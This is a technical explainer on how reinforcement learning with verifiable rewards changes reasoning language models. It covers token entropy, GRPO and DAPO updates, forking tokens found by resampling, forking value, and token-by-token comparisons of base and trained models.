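# Forking tokens and entropy collapse: where reinforcement learning changes a reasoning model

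## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and what token entropy measures

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Many then train it further on problems whose final answers a program can check. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem, the program compares its final answer with the known one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The Allen Institute for AI named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3* (2024), which presents a family of openly documented models. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to a base model, without first training it on human-written solutions.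 Other developers start from a model that has already had some further training, and "base model" then means that starting point.

RLVR makes models much better at reasoning, yet several research groups trace the improvement to a small minority of token choices. This raises the question of whether the model has learned anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR produces new reasoning abilities or draws on patterns already in the base model. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) distinguishes new knowledge, which widens the set of problems a model can solve, from changed behavior, which only helps it use what it has. According to the reweighting view, RLVR only makes the base model's existing behaviors more or less likely. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and *On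 the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) both describe the question as still debated.

### From logits to a written answer

At each step the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$, its probability is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user of the model chooses. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the temperature sharpens them to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and doubling it flattens them to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order of the tokens never changes. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token takes all the probability, and always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. Many experiments also use top-p sampling,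 which keeps only the likeliest tokens up to a total probability of, say, 0.95 and discards the rest.

The software draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A response is therefore a chain of draws, each of which depends on everything before it. In the language of reinforcement learning the model is a policy $\pi_\theta$, a rule with weights $\theta$ that gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities:

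$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the logarithm instead, which turns the product into a sum with one term per token. Because the probabilities multiply, a change at one position can greatly change the probability of a whole response. If one token's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.8 and those of the other thousand stay the same, every response that passes through that token becomes eight times as likely.

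### Token entropy and policy entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For the next-token distribution at position $t$, the token entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j}$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If three tokens have probabilities 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the three terms are 0.030, 0.078 and 0.046, which add up to about 0.15 nats. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the terms are 0.367, 0.367 and 0.347, and the entropy is about 1.08 nats, close to the maximum of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ for three options. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of choices, which is easier to interpret. It is about 1.2 in the first case and 2.9 in the second.

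*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats token entropy as a property of the position, not of the token the model samples there. The same word can be drawn from a nearly certain distribution in one sentence and a highly uncertain one in the next. Temperature also affects the entropy because it changes the probabilities used to calculate it.

A position can have high entropy without being important. A model may split its probability evenly among "so", "thus" and "hence" and continue identically after all three. It may also put 0.97 probability on a wrong minus sign, which gives the position very low entropy even though the unlikely alternative would have made the solution correct. A high-entropy token is a position in the top share of token entropy, usually the top 20%, whatever its effect on the outcome. A forking token is a position where a different plausible token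 would substantially change the outcome. Researchers do not always make this distinction. Wang and colleagues, for instance, call their high-entropy tokens forking tokens.

Policy entropy is the average of token entropy over the model's own responses. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines it by averaging within each response and then over responses and prompts:

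$$\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H_t\right]$$

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, compute the same quantity on batches of training prompts. People who run such training monitor it to gauge exploration. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats a low value as a sign that the policy has stopped trying alternatives and a very high value as a sign of incoherence. A rapid fall toward zero during training is called entropy collapse.

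Policy entropy is an average, so it doesn't show how randomness is distributed across positions. A policy with 0.2 nats at every position has the same policy entropy as one with zero at four positions out of five and 1.0 at the fifth, but only the second has a few uncertain choices surrounded by predictable text. The average is also taken over text that the model writes, and training changes that text. Policy entropy can therefore fall because the distributions sharpen, or because the model writes more passages that were already predictable.

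### One GRPO update, step by step

Many developers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO simplifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO commonly trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and instead compares several answers to the same question.

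At the start of an update, the current policy, temporarily frozen as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, generates a group of $G$ answers to each prompt. DeepSeek used $G = 16$ to train R1-Zero, the version of its model that came directly from the base model.

A program then checks each answer. For mathematics, it looks for the final result in a fixed place, such as a box, and compares it with the known solution. For code, it runs a set of tests. In the simplest scheme, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and any other answer gets 0. The reasoning itself is not rewarded, although some developers add a small reward for correct formatting. The original GRPO experiments scored answers with a learned reward model, which RLVR replaces with the checking program.

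Next comes the advantage, which expresses how much better an answer scored than the average for its prompt. With rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, answer $i$ receives

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is right, it gets +3.87 and the others −0.26. A rare success thus earns a strong push. When all the answers are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing in that round.

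GRPO then assigns $A_i$ to every token of answer $i$. For each token it forms the probability ratio

$$r_{i,t}(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

which compares the token's probability under the weights now in training with its probability when the model wrote the answer. The algorithm changes the weights so as to raise the average of

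$$\min\left(r_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\right)$$

over tokens and answers. A positive advantage pushes the token's probability up, and a negative one pushes it down. The clip function replaces any ratio outside its limits with the nearest limit. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token from a correct answer stops earning credit once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token from a wrong answer stops counting once its probability has fallen by 20%. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, the minimum keeps the unclipped term, and the push to correct it remains.

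Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio further, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, but does not hold the ratio in place. All tokens share the same weights, so an update made for one token can carry another past its limit. Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step after sampling, when every ratio equals 1, but it matters because developers take several steps on one batch of answers. DeepSeek, for example, split 8,192 answers into 16 smaller batches and updated the model after each. The width of the clip varies considerably between recipes. For the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which lets a token's probability grow elevenfold before the incentive ends.

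GRPO's last ingredient is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the policy. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between two distributions, with the average taken under the first:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_j P_j \log \frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

The penalty is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree and grows without limit as $P$ puts probability on tokens that $Q$ makes very unlikely. A coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. For R1-Zero, $\beta$ was 0.001, so the penalty constrained the policy only weakly, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps.

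### What DAPO changes

Many of the experiments on token entropy use *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO from researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. They removed the KL penalty, reasoning that a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point anyway.

DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, a change called clip-higher. Under the old limit, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. For a token at 0.9, the cap would be 1.08, which is above any possible probability, so the limit never applies. The limit therefore restrains rare tokens far more than common ones. Because increases compound, a rare token that rose exactly to its limit in every round would need 22 rounds to climb from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the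 new one. DAPO keeps the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would let the algorithm drive the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

DAPO's dynamic sampling discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, because they provide no training signal, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts with mixed results. DAPO also gives every token in the batch the same weight, whereas GRPO averages the loss within each answer first, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. DAPO penalizes answers longer than 16,384 tokens, increasing the penalty gradually up to the maximum length of 20,480 tokens.

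### One reward for thousands of tokens

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions earned a reward, and GRPO handles it crudely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that the method gives the same signal to every token of an answer. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) points out that a pivotal deduction and stylistic filler therefore receive the same advantage. R1-Zero's answers could run to 32,768 tokens, and later in training to 65,536, but each answer received a single reward.

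Comparing answers within the group does partly separate the tokens that mattered from those that didn't. In the earlier example, 4 of 16 answers were right. If all 16 begin with the same word, the upward and downward pushes on that word add up to zero, provided each token carries equal weight. If eight begin with "Let" and include all four successes, while the other eight begin with "To", the pushes favor "Let", whether or not the word affected the result. After a few dozen tokens, the answers have diverged. Most tokens then follow text that appears in only one answer, so each gets its push with no direct comparison to correct it. Over many prompts, accidental pushes should tend to cancel and useful ones accumulate, but no step in the procedure identifies the tokens that made the difference, so finding them takes separate experiments.

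### Comparing two models

One way to look for the effect of training is to show the base model and the trained model the same prompt and partial answer, then compare their next-token distributions. KL divergence can serve here but is awkward. Let the base model's probabilities be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and the trained model's 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The KL divergence is 0.77 nats from trained to base and 1.45 from base to trained. It also becomes infinite if the second distribution gives zero to a token that the first allows, as easily happens once top-p sampling has cut off the unlikely tokens. For these reasons *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from the midpoint between them:

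$$D_{\text{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

It is the same in both directions, always defined, and never more than $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. For the pair above it is about 0.22. A position where the divergence exceeds a set threshold is called a divergent token, so the number of these tokens depends on the threshold.

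Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, while Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much training changed them. If training moved the probabilities at a position from 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 to 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01, the model's most likely token would change but the entropy would stay at 0.15 nats. The divergence would be 0.59 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69.

Neither measure shows whether the model solves more problems. For that, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, averaged over a set of problems. With $k = 1$ it is ordinary average accuracy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Draw $n$ answers to a problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

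$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. Substituting the observed success rate $c/n$ for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$ gives values that are too low on average. With one correct answer in four and $k = 2$, the formula gives 0.50 and this substitution gives 0.44.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large $k$. For example, a base model might solve one problem half the time and another 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Training has raised average pass@1 from 26% to 45%. But at $k = 256$, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only the first. Yue and colleagues therefore use pass@k at large $k$ to look for the limits of what a model can do.

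The measure has its own weaknesses. A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts, so Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions. Yang stresses that the results also depend on the token limit. An answer that is cut off counts as wrong, so a base model that rambles may look unable to solve a problem when it has only run out of tokens.

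## Resampling studies of which tokens change the outcome

The most direct way to find out which tokens decide an answer is to replace one token and have the model finish the answer again many times. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this at every token of an answer and introduced the term "forking token". They proposed that replacing one token with another likely one can sometimes change the outcome, although most such replacements change only the wording.

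### Resampling an answer at every token

The model first writes one answer, the base path, by greedy decoding. At each position the researchers take every next token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them. They append each token to the text before it and have the model write 30 continuations. A second, cheaper model extracts the final answers from these continuations. The outcome distribution $o_t$ at position $t$ is the share of each final answer, weighted by the first model's probabilities.

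Suppose two tokens could come next, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, 90% of the continuations end in "21", but after B only 20% do. The share of "21" in $o_t$ is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If the base path continues with A, the share at the next position is 0.90. The curve can therefore jump at a token whose alternatives lead to different answers, but it stays flat if they all lead to the same answers.

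To find the jumps, Bigelow and colleagues reduced the outcome distribution at each position to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the answer. They then used a statistical model to divide this series of numbers into segments, fit a straight line to each, and estimate the probability of a break at every position. They counted an answer as having a change point if the estimated probability of one or more breaks was at least 90%.

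This test can overlook a fork where the base path takes the likelier branch. If A had a probability of 0.95, the curve would barely move at that token, even if B led somewhere else entirely. A second test covers such cases. At every position it adds up the probabilities of the alternatives whose outcome distribution lies far from that of the chosen token. From these sums it derives the chance of sampling to the end of the path without drawing any such alternative, which the paper calls survival. With two possible answers, "far" means a shift of about 42 percentage points. (The paper prints survival as one minus the product of the sums, which would rise with length. Its curves fall, as the usual product of one minus each sum would.)

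The researchers applied both tests to GPT-3.5, with about 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Answers with a change point | Mean survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Solve a simple yes-or-no puzzle | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice word problems in mathematics | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | Word problems with free answers | 27% | 0.18 |
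| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that require chaining facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story toward one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

In six of the seven tasks, most answers had no change point, and in most of those the model kept to one outcome from start to finish. Survival was still low in every task, even CoinFlip, because small risks at each token accumulate. For example, if the chance of leaving the path is 1% at each token, the chance of staying on it for 150 tokens is only 22%.

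Some of the forks were at words one would expect. One HotpotQA question involved an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The most common outcome was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia" and the distribution concentrated on Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Other forks were at punctuation. In a GSM8k problem about electricity consumption, whose correct answer was 21, both change points fell on an opening parenthesis. At the second, the leading final answer was $3,528 if the model opened the parenthesis and $504 if it wrote "by" instead.

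Some change points are tokens that affect the outcome only because they are part of it, rather than decisions about how to reason. In AQuA, MMLU and LastLetter, many change points come near the end. In one MMLU physics question, for example, the curve stayed level until the model wrote the first digit of its result, where "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%.

### How much of the variation is noise

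Analyzing a single answer this way took about a million tokens, which explains the small samples. Thirty continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true share of an answer is 50%, the standard error of the estimate is about 9 percentage points, so the curve would fluctuate even if the true share stayed constant throughout the text.

*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the fluctuation in these curves is sampling noise. The study used 100 questions from a small version of MMLU and two eight-billion-parameter models. It resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 at every sentence. With 200 continuations for each likely next token, and 1,000 on two of the questions, the curves became smooth nearly everywhere, with long stable stretches, but kept their sharp changes at a few points. The small fluctuations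 in low-sample curves are therefore mostly noise, since the disagreement between independent batches of samples shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, as pure sampling noise would.

That regularity also reduces the number of samples the analysis needs. The new estimator locates the change points, then averages the counts of neighboring positions within each segment. When the researchers resampled every fourth token with 30 continuations, smoothing improved accuracy as much as taking 3.3 times as many samples. With five continuations, it was equivalent to taking five times as many. But around the largest forks, where a gain would be most useful, the smoothed curve was slightly less accurate than the raw one on the 21 questions where they could test this.

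### High entropy as a substitute for resampling

Nobody could resample every token of a training run, even with a fraction of the compute per token. Measuring entropy takes almost no extra compute, because the model already calculates the next-token probabilities. Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens "forking tokens". They had Qwen3-8B, an already trained reasoning model from Alibaba, solve the 2024 and 2025 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, and computed the entropy at more than a million tokens.

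Entropy was distributed very unevenly across tokens. It was below 0.01 nats (1.01 effective choices) at 50.64% of the tokens, and above 0.672 nats (1.96 effective choices) at only 20%. The threshold for the top fifth is therefore close to the entropy of a fair coin toss, 0.693 nats.

Wang and colleagues then averaged the entropy for each token that occurred more than 100 times and examined the 100 tokens with the highest averages and the 100 with the lowest. The high-entropy group included connecting words such as "wait", "however", "unless", "thus" and "because", along with "suppose", "assume" and "define", which introduce assumptions in a derivation. The low-entropy group included word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. They concluded that high-entropy tokens determine the direction of the reasoning and low-entropy tokens continue in that direction.

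The word lists make this plausible but don't establish it. A connecting word opens a new clause, which can be phrased in many ways, so the word's entropy would be high even if every phrasing led to the same answer. Conversely, the parentheses in the GSM8k problem would look like mere formatting on any word list.

### Forking value

A quantity that connects the two meanings comes from Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, who needed it for a method of weighting tokens during RLVR. Let $Q(x)$ be the probability that the answer ends up correct if the next token is $x$. The forking value of a position is the variance of $Q$ when the model draws that token from its own distribution $\pi$:

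$$\nu = \text{Var}_{x \sim \pi}\, Q(x)$$

A variance equals half the average squared difference between two independent draws. Two draws of the same token differ by zero, so only unequal pairs contribute, and the forking value splits into two factors:

$$\nu = C\,\kappa, \qquad C = 1 - \sum_k \pi_k^2, \qquad \kappa = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Q_K - Q_L)^2 \mid K \neq L\right]$$

Here $K$ and $L$ are the two draws. The fork probability $C$ is the chance that they differ, which follows from the softmax. The fork consequence $\kappa$ measures how much the chance of success changes when they differ, and estimating it requires resampling.

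Selecting tokens by entropy can keep a choice that doesn't affect the outcome and discard one that does. If the model chooses between two synonyms with probability 0.5 each and succeeds equally often after both, the entropy is 0.69 nats, above the cutoff of 0.672 for the top fifth of tokens in Qwen3-8B. $C$ is 0.5, but $\kappa$ is zero, so the forking value is zero. If the model instead chooses between two steps with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and succeeds 80% of the time after the first and 10% after the second, the entropy is only about 0.33 nats, below the cutoff. But $C$ is 0.18 and $\kappa$ is $0.7^2/2 = 0.245$, so the forking value is 0.044.

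No formula based on the probabilities alone would solve this problem. Zhao and colleagues give the example of two fair coin tosses where the reward depends only on the second. Both positions have the same entropy and the same fork probability, but the forking value is 0 at the first and 0.25 at the second.

Forking value is also narrower than the original idea of a fork. At the parenthesis in the GSM8k problem, the leading answers on both branches were wrong. If neither branch could still lead to the correct answer, 21, the token changed the answer but had a forking value of zero. This suits RLVR, because the checking program gives both wrong answers the same reward.

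The forking values of an answer obey a simple law. Let $V_t$ be the chance of success just before token $t$. Each token moves this chance up or down, and by the end it has reached 1 or 0, so all the moves add up to $R - V_1$, the reward minus the initial chance of success. Before the model draws a token, the expected move is zero, because $V_t$ is already the average over the possible next tokens. Moves at different positions are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances simply add. The expected variance of the move at position $t$ is the expected forking value there, which gives

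$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\nu_t] = \text{Var}(R) = V_1(1 - V_1)$$

The total is largest, at 0.25, for a problem that the model solves half the time. It is 0.09 at a success rate of 90%, and zero for a problem that the model always or never solves.

Large forks must therefore be rare. Answers of any length can contain, on average, fewer than six positions with a forking value of 0.044 or more, because six would bring the total above 0.25. This holds for any model and any training method, so finding that few tokens have a large effect on success is not a discovery about reinforcement learning. Experiments still need to measure whether the total comes from a few large forks or from thousands of tiny ones, and whether those forks occur at the positions with high entropy.

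### Where the two meanings come apart

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, compared high-entropy tokens with tokens that serve planning. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings and kept the groups that occurred in the most solutions. "Let's try a different approach" is a typical planning phrase. They counted every token inside such a phrase as a planning token and all other tokens as execution. Most planning tokens fell in the top 30% by entropy, a wider band than the usual 20%, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens served planning.

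The second figure partly reflects how rare planning tokens are. If they make up less than 10% of the top 30% of tokens by entropy, high-entropy planning tokens are less than 3% of all tokens. Most planning tokens are high-entropy, so planning tokens in total are less than 6%. Even if the top 30% included all of them, it would still consist mostly of other tokens. The method also identifies planning by recurring phrases, without testing whether a different token would change the answer. Choosing the wrong year or variable would count as execution because it is specific to one problem, even if the answer depended on it. The comparison does show that most high-entropy tokens are not recognizable strategy, and Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that many are variations in phrasing or calculation.

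In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) had models decide whether two figures in a company's financial documents referred to the same fact. At one position, entropy was high because the candidates were "company" and "company's", but the choice made no difference to the meaning. This is a single example, and the paper does not report how often high-entropy tokens make no difference to the meaning.

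Pang and colleagues added a resampling step to remove them. They took the five positions with the highest entropy in each answer, tried the three likeliest alternatives at each and generated ten continuations per alternative. A position passed if, for at least one alternative, more than half of the continuations reached a different verdict. In a model that had learned from human-written explanations before RLVR, the tokens that passed were often about the task, such as "different", "annual" and "operating income". In a model trained with RLVR alone, they were more often words like "but", "because", "if" and "possible". So some of the connecting words on Wang and colleagues' list do change outcomes, but which ones do depends on the model's training. The procedure cannot find forks at low-entropy positions because it tests only the highest-entropy ones.

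Other work selects tokens by their own probability rather than by the entropy at their position. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, studied cases where a model writes "wait", "however" or "perhaps" despite giving the word a low probability. These words are among those with high average entropy, but they can also be drawn at low-entropy positions. If the model gives 0.95 to continuing the calculation, 0.03 to "wait" and 0.02 to some other word, the entropy is only 0.23 nats. That position falls outside the top fifth by entropy, yet drawing "wait" could start a new line of argument.

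Low-probability tokens aren't always useful either. The same range contains words such as "cost" and "fine", which are irrelevant to a mathematical argument. Huang and colleagues found that, within this low range, the useful words had a higher average probability than the irrelevant ones. During ordinary GRPO training, the low-probability uses of words like "wait" disappeared. A general entropy bonus made the irrelevant words more frequent instead of preserving the useful ones. The analysis relies on lists of words, though, and doesn't use resampling to measure how often a rare "wait" turns a wrong answer into a right one.

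### What low entropy rules out

Entropy is more reliable in the other direction. Zhao and colleagues prove a chain of inequalities:

$$\nu \le \tfrac{1}{2}C \le 1 - \pi_{\max} \le C \le H$$

where $\pi_{\max}$ is the probability of the likeliest token and $H$ the entropy in nats. Since $C$ is at most $H$, the forking value can never exceed half the entropy. At the half of Qwen3-8B's tokens with less than 0.01 nats, it is below 0.005.

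This limit applies to the effect of the model's own random sampling, not to the effect of changing the token by hand. In the earlier example of a wrong minus sign with probability 0.97, suppose the answer is correct exactly when the model writes the right sign. Replacing the wrong sign by hand would raise the chance of success from 3% to 100%, but the forking value is only 0.97 × 0.03, or 0.029, because the model rarely samples the right sign. RLVR learns from answers that the model samples, so the forking value is a better guide to how often the choice produces a useful training signal.

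The inequality also leaves open whether low-entropy tokens matter together. Fifty tokens at 0.005 would already add up to 0.25, the largest possible total, and a long answer contains thousands of low-entropy tokens. To measure this, Zhao and colleagues took 400 correct and 400 wrong answers by Qwen3-8B-Base and ranked the tokens of each answer by entropy. They drew positions from 16 bands of each ranking, branched on several possible next tokens and ran 48 continuations per branch. The experiment used 3.58 million continuations and almost three billion tokens.

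The fork consequence was highest in the top 0.25% of the ranking, about two tokens per answer. In correct answers, it was six times as large there as in the band from 2.5% to 20%. Measured as a difference in the chance of success, two different draws at those top positions were typically about 14 percentage points apart, compared with about 6 points in the lower band. Between 0.5% and 2.5%, the consequence was about twice that of the lower band. Between 2.5% and 20%, it showed no clear trend, although the fork probability kept falling. Over most of the top fifth, then, the model is more likely to branch at higher-entropy tokens, but there is little sign that the branching affects the outcome more when it happens.

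The top 20% of tokens by entropy held 62% of the total forking value in correct answers and 82% in wrong ones. This strong concentration supports using entropy as a rough filter. However, many researchers treat the top 20% as the set of forking tokens, which leaves out more than a third of the total in correct answers. Estimates of fork consequence beyond the top 20% are too noisy to show a trend. If anything, they are higher than in the 2.5% to 20% band for correct answers and lower for wrong ones.

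The relative sizes are more trustworthy than the absolute ones. In a coarser version of the experiment, with four branches per position, the forking values added up to 2.4 to 3 times the total that the identity allows. Averages over a band also hide differences within it. An average gap of 14 points could come from many moderate forks, or from a few decisive ones among tokens that don't affect the outcome. The long flat stretches in the curves of *Forking Fast* make the second explanation more likely.

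Another problem with a fixed entropy cutoff is that the model is more uncertain throughout wrong answers. In correct answers by Qwen3-8B-Base, average entropy fell from 0.76 nats for tokens just inside the top 20% by entropy to 0.50 for those just outside it. In wrong answers, it was still 0.70 for tokens between the 30% and 40% marks. A single cutoff near 0.67 nats would therefore select roughly twice as large a share of tokens from wrong answers as from correct ones, so Zhao and colleagues rank tokens within each answer.

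This profile also changes with training. In the base model, fork probability halves with every 11% of the ranking in correct answers and every 15.5% in wrong ones. Late in a training run with their own method, Zhao and colleagues found that this halving distance had fallen to about 5% for correct answers and had mostly risen, to about 34%, for wrong ones. Possible forks had become more concentrated in correct answers and more spread out in wrong ones. Fork probability alone cannot show whether the forks that change the outcome shifted in the same way.

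## Comparing the base and trained models token by token

Resampling shows which tokens affect the outcome within a single model. To find the tokens that RLVR changed, researchers run the base and trained models over the same finished answer and calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their next-token distributions at every position, which ranges from 0 to 0.69. They use a single answer because if each model wrote its own, the two would soon differ and could no longer be compared token by token.

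In *Sparse but Critical*, researchers from Alibaba and several universities compared Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model, with two models trained from it. One was trained with DAPO, and the other, SimpleRL, with GRPO and tighter limits on how far training could move the model. Each trained model wrote 32 answers to every AIME problem from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers measured the divergence at each token.

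### How few positions change

On the 2024 problems, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The DAPO model matched the base model closely at most positions even though its training had no KL penalty, a term that penalizes divergence from the starting model.

DAPO and SimpleRL differ in several ways. To isolate the effect of the upper clipping limit, the researchers trained another base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with DAPO twice, once with the usual limit of 0.28 and once with 0.2. With the higher limit, known as clip-higher, fewer positions had near-zero divergence and the largest divergences were smaller.

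The exact shares depend on how the divergence is measured. The researchers sampled with top-p 0.7 and calculated the divergence from the truncated distributions, so that it would reflect what the models could write. Truncation can hide a change or exaggerate it. If there are two candidate tokens and training raises the probability of the first from 0.72 to 0.99, only that token survives truncation in either model. The divergence is therefore zero, whereas the full distributions would give 0.09. If the probability instead rises from 0.69 to 0.72, the base model keeps both tokens and the trained model keeps one. The divergence is then 0.12, above the researchers' threshold of 0.1 for a divergent token, although the full distributions barely differ.

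They checked for this by repeating the calculation with estimates of the full distributions, and by sampling with top-p 0.8 and 0.9. Divergence stayed near zero at most positions each time. The finding that few positions change is therefore solid, but it is less certain which positions count as divergent, because some may only have crossed the truncation limit.

The pattern also held on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and in two more trained models: Qwen3-8B, which was trained for nearly twice as many steps as the 7B model, and Mistral-Small-24B. These checks matter because most token-by-token comparisons use Qwen models and mathematics problems.

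### Whose text the models read

Comparing the two models' predictions on text the trained model wrote may understate how differently they behave when each writes alone. After several hundred tokens in the trained model's style, the base model may predict more text in that style, even if it would rarely have started writing that way itself.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, avoided this by scoring text from the base model. They had three base models solve the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 with greedy decoding. At each token, they recorded whether a model trained from the same base model ranked a different token as most likely. Qwen2.5-7B had two trained versions, so there were four pairs of base and trained models.

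| Base model and training method | First choice changed | Changed to a token outside the base model's top five | Mean base rank of the new choice | Base entropy relative to unchanged positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.11% | 0.02% | 2.30 | 7.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.04% | 0.01% | 2.14 | 8.3 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 4.08% | 0.12% | 2.39 | 9.4 times |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.31% | 0.02% | 2.25 | 12.6 times |

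The trained model's most likely token differed from the base model's at only 1% to 4% of positions. These shares can't be compared directly with those for DAPO and SimpleRL, because a distribution can shift considerably without changing its most likely token. The share also depends on the training recipe. In the two rows for Qwen2.5-7B, it was four times as high for the PPO model as for the GRPO model, although both started from the same weights.

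Text from the base model has the opposite weakness. Greedy decoding always picks the base model's most likely next token, so the text never reaches situations that only the trained model creates. If training taught the model to write "Wait" and then check its work, this test would show where "Wait" became the first choice, but not the checking that follows.

The choice of text matters even more for measures with a sign. Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric, so it registers a change without indicating which tokens became more likely. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magnitude*, argue that the direction of the change is more informative than its size. They subtract the base model's log-probability for a token from the trained model's:

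$$\Delta \log p = \log \pi_{\text{RL}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A positive value means training made the token more likely. Qwen Pilot's *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, an earlier account of this work, compares this signed difference with entropy and divergence. Most values of all three measures are near zero, but only the signed difference separates the trained and base models by direction.

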